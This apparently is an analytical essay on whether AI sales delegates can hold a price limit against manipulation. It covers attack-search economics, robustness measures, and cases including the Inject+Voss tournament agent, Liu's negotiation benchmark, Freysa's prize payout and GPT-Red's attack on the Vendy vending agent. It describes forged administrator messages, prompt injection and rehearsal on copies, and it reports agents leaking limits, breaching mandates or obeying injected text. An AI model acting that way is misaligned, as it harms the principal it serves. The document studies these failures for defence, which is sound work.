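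Feedback can make the search much shorter. Suppose the delegate's replies reveal how many tokens at the start of each string are correct. The buyer can then find the 20 tokens one at a time, trying at most 100,000 options for each, or 2 million in total. If every reply let him rule out half of the remaining strings, he would need only about 332 tries, because 2^332 is roughly 10^100, the number of possible strings.

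*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to attacks on real models. It predicts that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks, and its experiments on seven language models closely matched this prediction. Revealing a model's reasoning, or the scores from which it chooses its words, leaked about half a bit more per query and reduced the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. If the rule holds exactly, a tenfold to hundredfold reduction implies that ordinary replies leak only about 0.005 to 0.06 bits each.

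However, an adaptive search helps a buyer only if the replies contain feedback. If the delegate gives the same refusal to every string except the one that breaks it, each refusal rules out a single string, and an adaptive search is no better than a blind one. Inside knowledge is more dangerous, because if someone who helped train the model planted the string, that person can break the delegate at the first attempt, and so can anyone he tells.

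Successful attacks on real models are seldom this isolated, and rewordings of them often work too. When many variations work and an attacker can tell near misses from hopeless attempts, the attacker can't estimate how long a search will take from the number of possible strings.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Robey and colleagues' intermediate standard sets a tolerance, ρ. An image classifier passes on a picture if the share of permitted changes that fool it is at most ρ. The overall measure is the share of pictures on which it fails. A smaller ρ is stricter. If all strings are weighted equally, the delegate with one fatal string would pass at any tolerance of 10^−100 or more.

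The tolerance determines how many random draws the seller can allow a buyer. If at most a share ρ of the messages work, the buyer's chance of success within k independent draws is at most 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, which is never more than kρ. To keep this chance below 1% over 1,000 draws, the seller needs ρ to be about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 random tests without a failure.

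Such tests would not protect her from a guided search. Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events. That complaint is reasonable if the disturbances are accidental, but a buyer looks for the rare events on purpose. They also cite evidence that the changes that fool image classifiers occupy only a small volume of the possible inputs. Attackers still find them quickly by following gradients.

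The standard is attractive mainly because it is easier to meet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the theoretical argument that learning to withstand most changes can require only as many examples as ordinary learning, while learning to withstand all of them can require arbitrarily many.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale instead. They measure the loss L under random changes as

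(E[L^r])^(1/r).

With r = 1, this is the ordinary average. A higher r gives more weight to the largest losses, and as r approaches infinity, the result approaches the largest loss.

In their experiments, two networks for reading handwritten digits had almost the same average loss under random changes (0.043 with ordinary training and 0.039 with training against attacks) but very different losses under a gradient attack (11.6 and 0.27). Random sampling also failed to reveal the ordinary network's weakness when r was high. With r = 1,000, an estimate from 2,000 random samples put that network's loss at 0.27, while a method that concentrated on changes with high losses put it at 4.5 using about the same number of steps.

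The exponent r is not a search budget, though, because changing it changes the score but not the buyer's chance of finding a failure. A delegate that always fails on a share p of messages, and never on the rest, has a score of p^(1/r). If the only failure is one fatal string with a share of 10^−100, the score is 10^−100 at r = 1, 0.1 at r = 100 and about 0.8 at r = 1,000. Rice and colleagues designed the scale to describe how losses are spread over inputs, but a seller also needs to know how a buyer would search those inputs.

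### What a search budget contains

The number of queries is the easiest part of a budget to measure, and most published tests report it, but it means little unless the tester also describes the attacker. In the Google DeepMind tests, the strongest attacker broke a model that three others could not break with the same number of queries. The formal measure is the maximum over every strategy, which corresponds to a perfectly skilled attacker, but a real test can use only the attackers that exist. Automated attackers also make skill easier to obtain, so a seller cannot judge the threat from how clever her buyers seem.

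How much the buyer learns from each query depends on his access to the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define its behaviour), the buyer can run the model himself and calculate gradients.

The cost of attempts and the risk of detection affect how much of his budget a buyer is willing to use. In the running example, he gains $10,000 by paying 110 and $50,000 by paying 70. Suppose each live attempt succeeds with probability p, and the seller notices a failed attempt with probability d and then refuses to deal with him. If writing messages costs nothing, it is worth his while to try only if

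40,000 × p > 10,000 × d × (1 − p).

If she notices every failure, he should try only if p is above 20%. If she notices one failure in ten, he should try whenever p is above about 2.4%. This deterrent requires her to commit to turning away a buyer who might still have paid 110, and he may doubt that commitment. It also fails if he can return under another name.

The buyer can avoid these risks by rehearsing on a copy or simulation of the delegate. Suppose one new message in 1,000 works, and the seller allows only three live attempts. Without rehearsal, the buyer has a 0.3% chance of success. If he first tries 5,000 messages on a copy, he has a 99% chance of finding one that works there. If such a message works on the real delegate half the time, a single live attempt gives him about a 50% chance of success. At one cent per rehearsal, the search costs $50 for a possible gain of $40,000.

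Reducing the limit from three live attempts to one would hardly help the seller against this buyer. She would do better to make rehearsal less useful, since his copy of her delegate may lack her private instructions, her filters or the latest version of the model. A company that hosts the model might also notice thousands of attempted manipulations from one account. But secrecy alone isn't reliable protection, because instructions leak and some attacks work on several models. If her delegate runs on a model with published weights, a buyer can rehearse on his own computer, where no hosting company would notice.

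### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also rely on systems that fail the strict test. A cipher with a 128-bit key has a fatal string by design, because anyone who guesses the key can read the messages. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and users trust the cipher because the best known attack would require far more computing power than anyone has. For nearly all ciphers in use, nobody has proved that a faster attack is impossible.

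Mądry and colleagues compare their approach with that of cryptography, which assumes that attackers have limited computing power. They instead assume that attackers rely on gradients, partly because researchers understand too little about how hard many machine-learning problems are. The comparison supports measuring delegates' robustness within a search budget, since a commitment can hold even if some message would break it.

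But cipher designers make sure that a nearly correct key reveals nothing about the right one. Language models tend to respond in similar ways to similar messages. This makes them useful, but it also lets a buyer use the responses to guide a search. A cipher's designer can also double the work of a blind search by adding one bit to the key, while a delegate has no comparable setting.

The key also differs from a delegate's weaknesses in that its owner chooses it at random, knows what it is, and can replace it if it leaks. The weaknesses arise from training, the seller usually doesn't know what they are, and other delegates running on the same model are likely to share them. If buyers learn of a weakness, the seller may have to wait for the developer to fix it.

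Experts may attack the same cipher for decades, so the effort required by the best known attack becomes a fairly dependable estimate of how hard the cipher is to break. Language models are often replaced within months, and their measured robustness can fall sharply even sooner, as Claude Opus 4.5's did when Anthropic obtained a stronger attacker. Every test gives only a lower limit on what the best search within a budget could achieve, and for a delegate that limit can be far too low. A seller should repeat her tests whenever a clearly stronger attacker becomes available to her buyers, even if her delegate has not changed.

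## Evidence from AI agents that negotiate and sell

Security tests usually measure whether an attacker can make a model do something unrelated to its task, such as sending an email nobody requested. A buyer, however, wants a seller's delegate to do its ordinary job of selling, but on terms worse for the seller than its mandate allows.

Attack success rates from security tests may overstate the risk in bargaining, because a delegate with a limit of 110 can check every offer against that number. They may also understate it, because a delegate can ignore an instruction in a web page but has to consider a buyer's messages, and a lower price can look like a reasonable compromise. Much less evidence comes from agents that actually bargain or sell, and some of it concerns delegates that reveal a limit rather than break it.

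### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, researchers led by Michelle Vaccaro of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held an online tournament for AI negotiators. Participants from over 40 countries wrote instructions for an agent and refined them in practice negotiations over a used lamp. The final agents then met in a round robin with three scenarios, ranging from haggling over furniture to agreeing a contract with several terms. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports over 180,000 negotiations in total, including nearly 400 by the overall winner. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the organisers scored agents on their efficiency, the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created jointly and the impression they made on their counterparts.

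One of the agents that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for the offers the counterpart planned to make, including its final one. Whenever the counterpart later made an offer less generous than the limit it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how Inject+Voss was supposed to accept that, a tactic from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

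Taivo Pungas, who wrote the agent Inject+Voss, won the prize for most value claimed. Pungas recalls in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that other agents tended to stand by the preferences they had disclosed. However, Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall score. That lower score would do little to help a seller whose delegate faces such a buyer only once.

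Pungas also tried to convince agents that they had already offered him a good price and to exploit their safety training, but neither method worked. He had more success with a series of gradually worse proposals, each with some absurd extra such as a bag of chips. This kept the other agent talking until it revealed its minimum and accepted it.

The tournament's software may have made injection easier. According to Pungas, it passed every negotiation message to the model in the form normally used for a user's instructions, labelled with its author. A delegate that receives its counterpart's messages through a separate channel might resist injection better. Pungas works for Pactum, which builds AI negotiators, and he recommends combining language models with conventional software, so he has a commercial interest in the weaknesses he reports. But the organisers drew the same conclusion about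 injection from their own data.

### Revealing a limit and breaking it

These methods did not necessarily make any agent breach its mandate. An agent that accepts the lowest price its mandate allows has bargained badly but stayed within the mandate.

The difference matters to a seller. Suppose she tells her delegate to get as much as it can and to accept nothing below 90. It would normally get 111, but if it reveals her limit, the buyer can offer 90 and wait. If the delegate then accepts, she gets 21 less than usual even though it obeyed her.

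If she is using the delegate as a commitment, the same disclosure can help her. Her limit is now 110, and Schelling's argument requires the buyer to know it. A buyer who learns that the delegate will accept 110 and nothing less pays 110. She should keep private that the item is worth only 60 to her, because a buyer who knew this would realize that she would still gain from a sale at 70. He might then put more effort into manipulating the delegate, or contact her directly. She can leave the 60 out of the instructions, because the delegate doesn't need it to enforce a limit of 110.

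Keeping a number out of the delegate's instructions is safer than telling the delegate to keep it secret. In one of OpenAI's tests, Wallace and colleagues saw their automated attacker, GPT-Red, find a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Six are enough to identify a price limit between 60,000 and 120,000 if it is in whole thousands.

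### Measuring fidelity to a mandate

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured disclosure and breach separately. His benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has agents negotiate for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The principal sets a limit the agent must never cross, and a range just inside it where the agent must ask before accepting. In many cases the agent must also protect certain facts or documents.

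The counterpart follows a script. It opens with a poor offer and concedes by a fixed rule that takes account of what the agent reveals. If the agent states its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that and concedes no further. Liu ran each of 252 situations with seven versions of the counterpart. One was cooperative, two bargained harder, and four differed from the cooperative version only in what they said. This design lets him attribute a change in the result to a particular tactic.

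His main score, faithful success, requires the agent to reach the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. A program checks this from the record of the negotiation, so the score does not depend on a second model's judgement.

Liu tested 17 models with published weights on 1,435 scenarios. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based agent, which he wrote with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built, reached 92%. The table below shows how the models' failures differed. The first three results columns are shares of all negotiations, and the last is a share of those in which the counterpart injected an instruction.

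| Model | Revealed the limit | Agreed to terms worse than the limit | Acted without required approval | Followed an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6% | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 5% | 4% | 35% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 48% | 1% | 2% | 49% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% | 20% | 40% |
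| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 26% | 9% | 15% |

Granite revealed its limit in almost half of its negotiations but went beyond it in only 1%, so it would be a poor choice for a seller who wants to keep her limit private and a much better one for a seller who has already announced it. Of the 17 models, all but Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, revealed their limits more often than they went beyond them.

Fifteen of the models broke their principal's limit in 6% of negotiations or fewer. A model can have a low rate because it makes few deals, which gives it few chances to make a bad one. For example, gpt-oss-20b broke the limit in 4% of negotiations but reached agreement in only 29%, so roughly one in seven of its deals was worse than its principal allowed.

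Under Liu's rules, the rule-based agent normally captured 70% of the available gain above its limit, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence stating the limit. Liu also added such a sentence to the first message of two language models. This reduced their share of the available gain by about 30 percentage points in cases where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence and had not disclosed the limit on their own. Liu notes that real AI counterparts often fail to exploit a limit they know, so these losses are closer to a worst case than to what would be expected in practice.

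The four tactics that changed only the counterpart's words had very different effects. Compared with the cooperative counterpart, injected instructions raised the share of negotiations with any breach by 16 percentage points, and pretexts for extracting private information raised it by 4 points. Claims that an offer was about to expire raised it by 1 point, which was not a clear effect, and an invented legal or policy cap made no measurable difference.

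This is the best evidence that weakness to prompt injection carries over to bargaining. It doesn't show how often injection makes a delegate sell too cheaply, because Liu's injected texts asked for identity details or told the agent to accept the current offer. An agent that gives away a passport number has breached its duties but has not sold below its limit. The results for urgency and false authority also don't show that argument is harmless, because the counterpart read from static templates and could not try a better argument after the first one failed.

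The results may also be out of date for the strongest systems. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and he ran the ones he did test with little or no extended reasoning.

### Breaches without an attacker

Liu's models averaged only 38% on faithful success even with the cooperative counterpart, and 25% when the counterpart injected instructions. Most of the failures therefore happened without any manipulation. A security test would miss them because it measures only what an attacker achieves.

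Changes to the mandate were one cause. In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 15% violated the new limit, but almost all of these would have satisfied the old one, so the agents had apparently kept applying the old limit. A seller avoids this problem if she fixes her limit before the negotiation and never changes it, which also makes her commitment more credible.

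*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied consumer markets in which both sides delegate to AI agents, without adding an attacker. It found that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, and that different models got very different results for their users. An agent that exceeds its user's budget has breached its mandate, whether or not the seller intended this.

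Project Vend shows what can happen when an agent's mandate is loose. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, they told it to make a profit, warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and let it talk to customers over the office's messaging system. An instruction to make a profit does not forbid any particular sale, so when a customer talks the agent into a discount, the owner loses money, but it is hard to say at what price the agent breached its mandate.

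Customers may not need to push AI agents very hard to get concessions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company's agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent offered customers credits on terms that amounted to a very bad loan for the business. In *Hacking the AI Vending Machine*, the blogger giwan (2025) writes that later versions of the project, including one that the Wall Street Journal deliberately tried to break, used more capable models that people could still persuade. This is one outsider's impression, but it fits Andon Labs' account.

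Eagerness to please and obedience to injected instructions are separate weaknesses. A developer could train a model to ignore every forged system message and still leave it too willing to give a sympathetic customer a discount. A seller therefore cannot conclude from good scores on injection tests that her delegate will bargain firmly.

Making an agent stricter can cause it to lose deals. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B protective instructions from another benchmark, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points. A rule-based agent that never conceded anything did even worse, because its counterpart walked away 97% of the time.

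### Freysa and the 482nd attempt

The Freysa game of November 2024 is the closest thing to a public test of a pure commitment. Its developers gave an AI agent, Freysa, control of a cryptocurrency prize and told it never to release the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the instructions told Freysa that "you will fail regardless of anything that is said" if it decided to send the money. Anyone could pay a fee to message Freysa, and a player who persuaded it to release the money would win the whole prize.

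Messages cost about $10 at first, and the price rose as the prize grew, capped at $4,500. The cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist reports that 70% of each fee went into the prize and 30% to the developers. When another site, ForkLog, counted 461 messages from 183 people, nobody had succeeded. The 482nd message succeeded when the prize was $47,316.05 and a message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

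According to The Decoder, the winner posed as an administrator and convinced Freysa that its function for releasing money was for receiving it. He then offered a $100 donation, and Freysa paid out the prize while trying to accept it. He had persuaded Freysa that its rule did not cover what it was about to do, so he never had to argue for breaking the rule. Schelling's casuistry includes this kind of argument over what a commitment's terms mean. A price limit leaves less room for such arguments than a rule about the purpose of a software function, but a buyer could still dispute what counts as part of the price.

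One success in 482 attempts is an attack success rate of 0.2%. Someone who stopped testing after 461 messages would have reported 0%. Neither figure reliably predicts how quickly the next group of players would have won. Even if every message had the same independent chance of success, a first success on the 482nd attempt is consistent with chances from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130, at the 95% confidence level. The probability of success within 100 attempts, q(100), could then be from 0.5% to 54%. The messages also came from 195 people of varying skill, so the true uncertainty is larger.

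The fees made it expensive to search for a winning message. If the whole prize came from fees, the players together paid about $67,600, or $140 per message, and lost over $20,000 as a group. At the final price of $449, a message was worth sending only if it had at least a 0.95% chance of success. The average success rate was well below that, but the fee did not deter the winner, who only had to believe that his own idea was better than average. A seller can't normally charge buyers that much per message, so her delegate may face far more attempts than Freysa did.

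### GPT-Red and the vending machine

OpenAI's office also has a vending machine run by Vendy, an AI agent that Andon Labs built. Vendy talks to customers, tracks stock, orders products and sets prices. Wallace and colleagues used it to test whether GPT-Red could manipulate a working business system without full knowledge of the model and software behind it.

GPT-Red had three goals: to reduce the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system permitted; to make Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50; and to cancel another customer's order. It had a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, where it could see the simulated agent's actions as well as its replies. The simulation closely resembled the real system, according to OpenAI's 2026 announcement of GPT-Red.

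After trying many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real machine and achieved all three goals. It added false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The price never went below the permitted minimum, but that limit did little to protect the owner's profit. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said in July 2026 that new safeguards were being tested.

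The attack success rate on the real machine is not enough to judge this result. Suppose the log showed three messages and three successes. The rate would be 100% whether Vendy obeyed every customer who claimed to be an administrator or had only a few obscure weaknesses that took thousands of simulated messages to find. A customer who could not rehearse would be far more likely to succeed against the first system.

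An owner can also underestimate the risk by assuming that attackers don't rehearse. If one message in 1,000 works for each of three goals, an attacker who sends one unrehearsed message per goal has a one in a billion chance of achieving all three, but an attacker who has rehearsed could achieve them all.

A useful report of such a test would give separate counts of rehearsals and live attempts, and describe how closely the copy matched the real system. The closeness of that match determines how far the Vendy result applies elsewhere. An ordinary customer does not get an accurate simulation of the shop, but if many sellers use the same commercial delegate, a buyer could obtain one and practise on it.

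The test covered only one system, Vendy, and the company that attacked it had trained an unusually strong attacker. The test therefore shows that rehearsed attacks can transfer to a real sales agent, but not how often they do.

### The missing measurement

A seller would most like to know q(k) for a delegate with a fixed limit when the buyer can revise his messages after each refusal. None of this evidence measures it. Liu's benchmark ran each scenario once per model, against a scripted counterpart. The MIT competition awarded prizes for the value an agent claimed, and an agent could rank high without breaking any limit, so the rankings don't measure how often limits fail. Freysa and the vending machine were single cases, and Freysa ended at the first success.

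Liu's data could provide a first approximation, because each situation appears with seven versions of the counterpart. A model that broke its limit in 1% of the 1,435 scenarios did so about 14 times. If each breach occurred in a different situation, a buyer who tried all seven versions would succeed in 14 of the 205 situations, or 7%. If the breaches were concentrated in as few situations as possible, he would succeed in two, or 1%. Liu plans to release the records of every negotiation, so other researchers could check how the breaches were distributed.

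Seven prepared approaches are still a weak substitute for a buyer who learns. In the security tests, models that resisted a fixed set of attacks often failed against an attacker that could adapt, and there is no obvious reason why bargaining would be different. But Liu's models kept to a stated limit far better than they kept secrets or ignored injected instructions, so a high success rate for attacks in a security test could greatly overstate the risk of a sale below 110. Current data do not show which effect is larger.

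Researchers could settle this with existing tools. They could replace Liu's scripted counterpart with an adaptive attacker that sees only the delegate's messages, give the delegate one fixed price limit, and record the share of situations in which it agrees to a price worse than that limit within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Running the test with and without letting the attacker rehearse on a copy of the delegate would show how much a buyer gains from practice. Simulated markets such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source environment that Liu cites, might let them run the test on a large scale. Until someone publishes such results, a seller who wants to know how well her delegate resists these attacks has to run the test herself.

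## Which measure determines commitment value

A seller who can estimate how often buyers will break her delegate can turn the estimate into an expected price. In the running example, with prices in thousands of dollars, the delegate sells at 110 if it holds and at 70 if the buyer manipulates it. If q is the probability that he succeeds before the negotiation ends, the expected price is

110 × (1 − q) + 70 × q = 110 − 40q.

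She would get 90 by bargaining in person, so the delegate's commitment value is 20 − 40q. This is positive only if q is below one half.

The table below applies the formula to success rates from the security tests described earlier. Those tests did not involve bargaining, so the prices only illustrate the arithmetic. The Opus 4.5 rates come from The Decoder, and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which used a different set of attacks.

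| Model | Attempts | q | Expected price | Commitment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 108.1 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 96.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 84.8 | −5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | 109.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | 102.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 43.9% | 92.4 | 2.4 |

A seller who knew only the 4.7% figure would send the delegate and expect 108.1. Against a buyer with 100 attempts she would get 84.8, which is worse than bargaining in person. Under the simple model that fitted the Opus 4.5 results, q passes one half at about 20 attempts.

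The choice of measure also affects how much she should pay for protection. In Anthropic's coding test, adding a detector of injected instructions to Opus 5 reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from 13 of 40 to 4. The detector is worth about $150 per sale if she uses the per-attempt rates as q, and $9,000 if she uses the shares of scenarios broken.

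The break-even point of one half depends on how bad a failure is. If a manipulated delegate gave the item away instead of selling it at 70, the expected price would be 110 − 110q, and the delegate would beat bargaining in person only if q were below 18%.

### Why the buyer's search matters

The case for judging a delegate by what a search can find rests on five premises:

1. The buyer gains if the delegate breaches its mandate.
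2. He can search for a manipulation that works.
3. One success is enough.
4. Failed attempts cost him little.
5. A working manipulation lies within his search budget.

If all five are true, the buyer will probably break the delegate, no matter how rarely it fails on average. But each can be false, and research on the economics of computer crime suggests when.

Gaining access to something valuable is often easier than profiting from it. Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to send the money on irreversibly, and recruiting them is the bottleneck. A thief who wants money will continue only if his average gain, counting failures, exceeds his average cost. But a buyer who gets the delegate to sell at 70 needs no further step to profit, because the sale itself gives him the extra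 40. Many buyers will exploit such a breach, though some will refrain out of honesty or fear of a lawsuit.

Attackers' ability to search is less certain. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, which limits what they can practise on. What they learn may also go out of date. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a study of a public competition, reports that attacks that had worked on ChatGPT worked poorly when replayed on it later, largely because its developer kept updating it. Herley adds that the internet has far too few attackers for each of its two billion users to face a persistent one, and that most people escape harm because nobody targets them.

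However, a buyer who is already negotiating has found his target, and the delegate has to talk to him. An update protects the seller only if it arrives between the buyer's rehearsal and the sale and removes the weakness the buyer found. The buyer can make this less likely by rehearsing on the morning of the sale.

In a single final sale, one success is enough, because the delegate's earlier refusals no longer matter once it has agreed to 70. A single success matters much less to someone who attacks many targets for a small profit on each. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most internet users come to no harm in a given year when nearly all of them have some weakness. They answer that a mass attacker has to make money over all his attempts. A trick that occasionally opens a bank account can still lose money overall when tried on a million people.

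Failed attacks can also hurt the buyer, since each one gives the seller another chance to notice what he is doing. Detection works best against crude attacks, such as a forged message from the seller's manager. A plea of hardship or a quibble over what the price includes looks like ordinary haggling, and a seller who turned away everyone who tried one would lose honest customers. The buyer can also practice on a copy of the delegate, where the seller never sees his failed attempts.

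The last premise is empirical. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the deterministic defences it tested had almost no robustness against adaptive attackers with full access to the model's internals. It also says that this does not make the defences useless in practice. A buyer normally lacks full access to the internals. Recent models such as Opus 5 are harder to break with realistic resources, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection test it includes.

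These results are less reassuring because stronger attackers have often broken models that withstood weaker ones. But a seller should not assume that every delegate has a flaw her buyers have the resources to find. If that premise is false and the other four are true, the commitment holds. She therefore needs to know q for the search her buyers are likely to conduct.

The argument does not support the strict worst case. Herley criticises the same all-or-nothing standard in computer security. If stopping every attack but one is no better than stopping none, almost no precaution has value by itself, and there is no basis for choosing between precautions. He accepts the strict standard only when the asset is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing.

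Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief seeking financial gain. In the running example, a seller would compare the cost of finding a working manipulation with the $40,000 it would save the buyer.

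### How long a buyer should keep trying

A search of up to k attempts is worthwhile for the buyer if his expected gain, 40q(k), exceeds its expected cost. If each attempt costs c, the total is at most k × c, and usually less because he stops when he succeeds.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, an attempt is worth making when 40p is greater than c. A failure doesn't change either number, so the buyer should either pay 110 at once or keep trying until he succeeds or the seller stops him. With a 1% chance per attempt, he should keep trying as long as each attempt costs less than $400.

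In practice the chance of success usually falls with each failure, as it did for Opus 4.5. After k failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(q(k + 1) − q(k)) / (1 − q(k)).

The buyer should stop once 40 times this chance is less than c. The table below applies the rule to the simple model of Opus 4.5, in which 63% of cases have a 7.5% chance of giving way on each attempt and the rest never give way. The table assumes the buyer knows these figures but not which kind of case he faces.

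| Cost per attempt | Attempts before he gives up | Chance that he succeeds | Seller's expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 110 | 63% | 84.8 |
| $100 | 51 | 62% | 85.3 |
| $1,000 | 16 | 45% | 92.0 |
| $1,500 | 7 | 26% | 99.4 |
| $2,000 | 0 | 0% | 110.0 |

The delegate has the same weaknesses in every row. Raising the cost from $1 to $100 earns the seller only about $500 more, because even $100 is small compared with the buyer's possible gain. At $1,000, using the delegate becomes better than bargaining in person, and at $2,000 the buyer never starts.

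Few sellers could charge $1,000 per message, but threatening to turn away a buyer caught cheating has a similar effect. If the seller notices one failed attempt in ten, each failure costs the buyer about $1,000 on average, and a buyer who is caught can't try again.

A buyer who learns from his failures may continue for longer than this rule suggests. For example, his first ten attempts might have no chance of success but teach him enough to give the eleventh an even chance. At $1,000 per attempt, he would spend $11,000 for an expected gain of $20,000, although none of the first ten attempts is worthwhile in itself. A seller would be wrong to assume that he will give up after a few expensive failures.

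### When few buyers search

Many buyers will never look for a weakness. Let s be the share who do, and suppose for now that the delegate always holds against the others. The expected price is then

110 − 40sq.

A low s, the share of buyers who search, can make up for a high q. Even with q at 63%, the delegate does better than bargaining in person as long as s is below 79%.

The seller must also allow for accidental failures. If the delegate gives way by accident to a share a of the buyers who aren't searching, the expected price becomes

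110 − 40 × (sq + (1 − s)a).

An ordinary benchmark average estimates the second term in the brackets, if the test messages resemble real buyers' messages. Suppose a is 1% and q is 63%. If fewer than about one in 64 buyers searches, accidents cost the seller more than manipulation does, and the average is the more useful measure. If one in five buyers searches, manipulation costs her nearly 16 times as much as accidents, and even a perfect score on ordinary conversations would save her only about $320 per sale.

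s is hard to estimate because it depends on the delegate and on what is at stake. Buyers who would not spend an evening trying to save $40 may well spend one trying to save $40,000. The seller should therefore weight s by the money at risk. If 5 buyers in 100 search, but their purchases account for half the money she could lose, the relevant share is one half.

A buyer who makes a business of exploiting weak delegates also has to find them. Suppose one seller in 10,000 has a delegate worth attacking, and the buyer needs one target in 20 to pay off. By Herley's calculation, the buyer needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among those sellers as among the rest. Without one, wasted attempts can consume his profits. Herley suggests making such searches harder with decoys that look like profitable targets. But a seller who advertises which AI service handles her sales may be giving the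 buyer the sign he needs.

Past data can also become misleading. A cheap automated tool could let thousands of buyers who lacked the skill or patience to search start doing so, and s could rise suddenly even though the delegate had not changed.

### Small deals, large deals and reversible deals

In the earlier example, $50 of rehearsals gave the buyer about an even chance of success. At those odds, rehearsing is worthwhile for a single sale in which a breach would gain him $40,000, because the expected gain is $20,000. If the same $40,000 were split evenly across 1,000 separate sales, a breach in any one of them would gain him only $40, and it wouldn't be worth spending $50 on rehearsals for an expected gain of $20.

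The average is therefore a better guide for small deals, where the seller also gets early warning of problems. If accidental failures rise from 1% to 3% over a few hundred sales, she can change the delegate or stop using it. In a single large sale, she may not discover a problem until she has already taken the loss.

However, small deals lose this protection if the buyer can use the same message in all of them. Over 1,000 sales, his $50 search again has an expected gain of $20,000. The protection therefore depends on how much he can gain from one discovery before someone stops him, not just on the size of each sale.

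A large deal also exposes the seller to risk that the expected price doesn't reflect. With q at 2.0%, she expects 109.2 but will receive either 110 or 70. Someone who sells hundreds of similar items can rely on the average, but a person selling her only valuable asset may prefer a certain 90 if a price of 70 would ruin her.

Reversible deals make failures less costly. If the seller can undo a share v of the bad sales and still get 110 for the item, the expected price is

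110 − 40q × (1 − v).

With q at 63% and v at one half, this is 97.4 instead of 84.8. The buyer's expected gain also falls by half, so he should give up sooner, which reduces q as well. However, she cannot undo every breach. Cancelling a sale returns the item, but the buyer still knows any confidential information that the delegate revealed.

### One flaw in many copies

The calculations for a single sale can greatly underestimate how much a buyer is willing to spend. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who finds an unreported flaw in software that many organisations use. The thief decides whether to look for flaws based on what he could take from all of those organisations. An organisation can therefore be at risk even if breaking its system would cost more than that system alone is worth.

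They first consider a thief who attacks one target after another. Let u be the chance that an attack works, g the gain if it does, and r the chance that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. If he can always find another similar target, his expected total gain is

ug + (1 − r)ug + (1 − r)²ug + … = ug / r.

The terms shrink because the attacker can use the flaw again only if nobody has yet found and fixed it. Schechter and Smith also subtract the expected punishment from ug.

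A message that works half the time, gains $40,000 per success and has a 10% chance of exposure at each use yields an expected total of $200,000. A buyer could rationally spend nearly that much searching for it, even though no single seller has more than $40,000 at stake. Doubling the chance of exposure would halve the total to $100,000. Similarly, Schechter limited his example of a $1,000 barrier protecting $100 to thieves who cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

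A thief can also attack many targets at once, before anyone can respond. In Schechter and Smith's model, he may lose everything he has taken if he is detected at any one target. He adds another target only if the expected gain from it outweighs the added risk to the rest. If each target is worth the same and adds one percentage point to the risk of losing everything, he does best by attacking about 50, with an even chance of keeping the proceeds. Someone who buys from 50 copies of a delegate on the same afternoon faces a similar choice if the sellers can cancel the sales.

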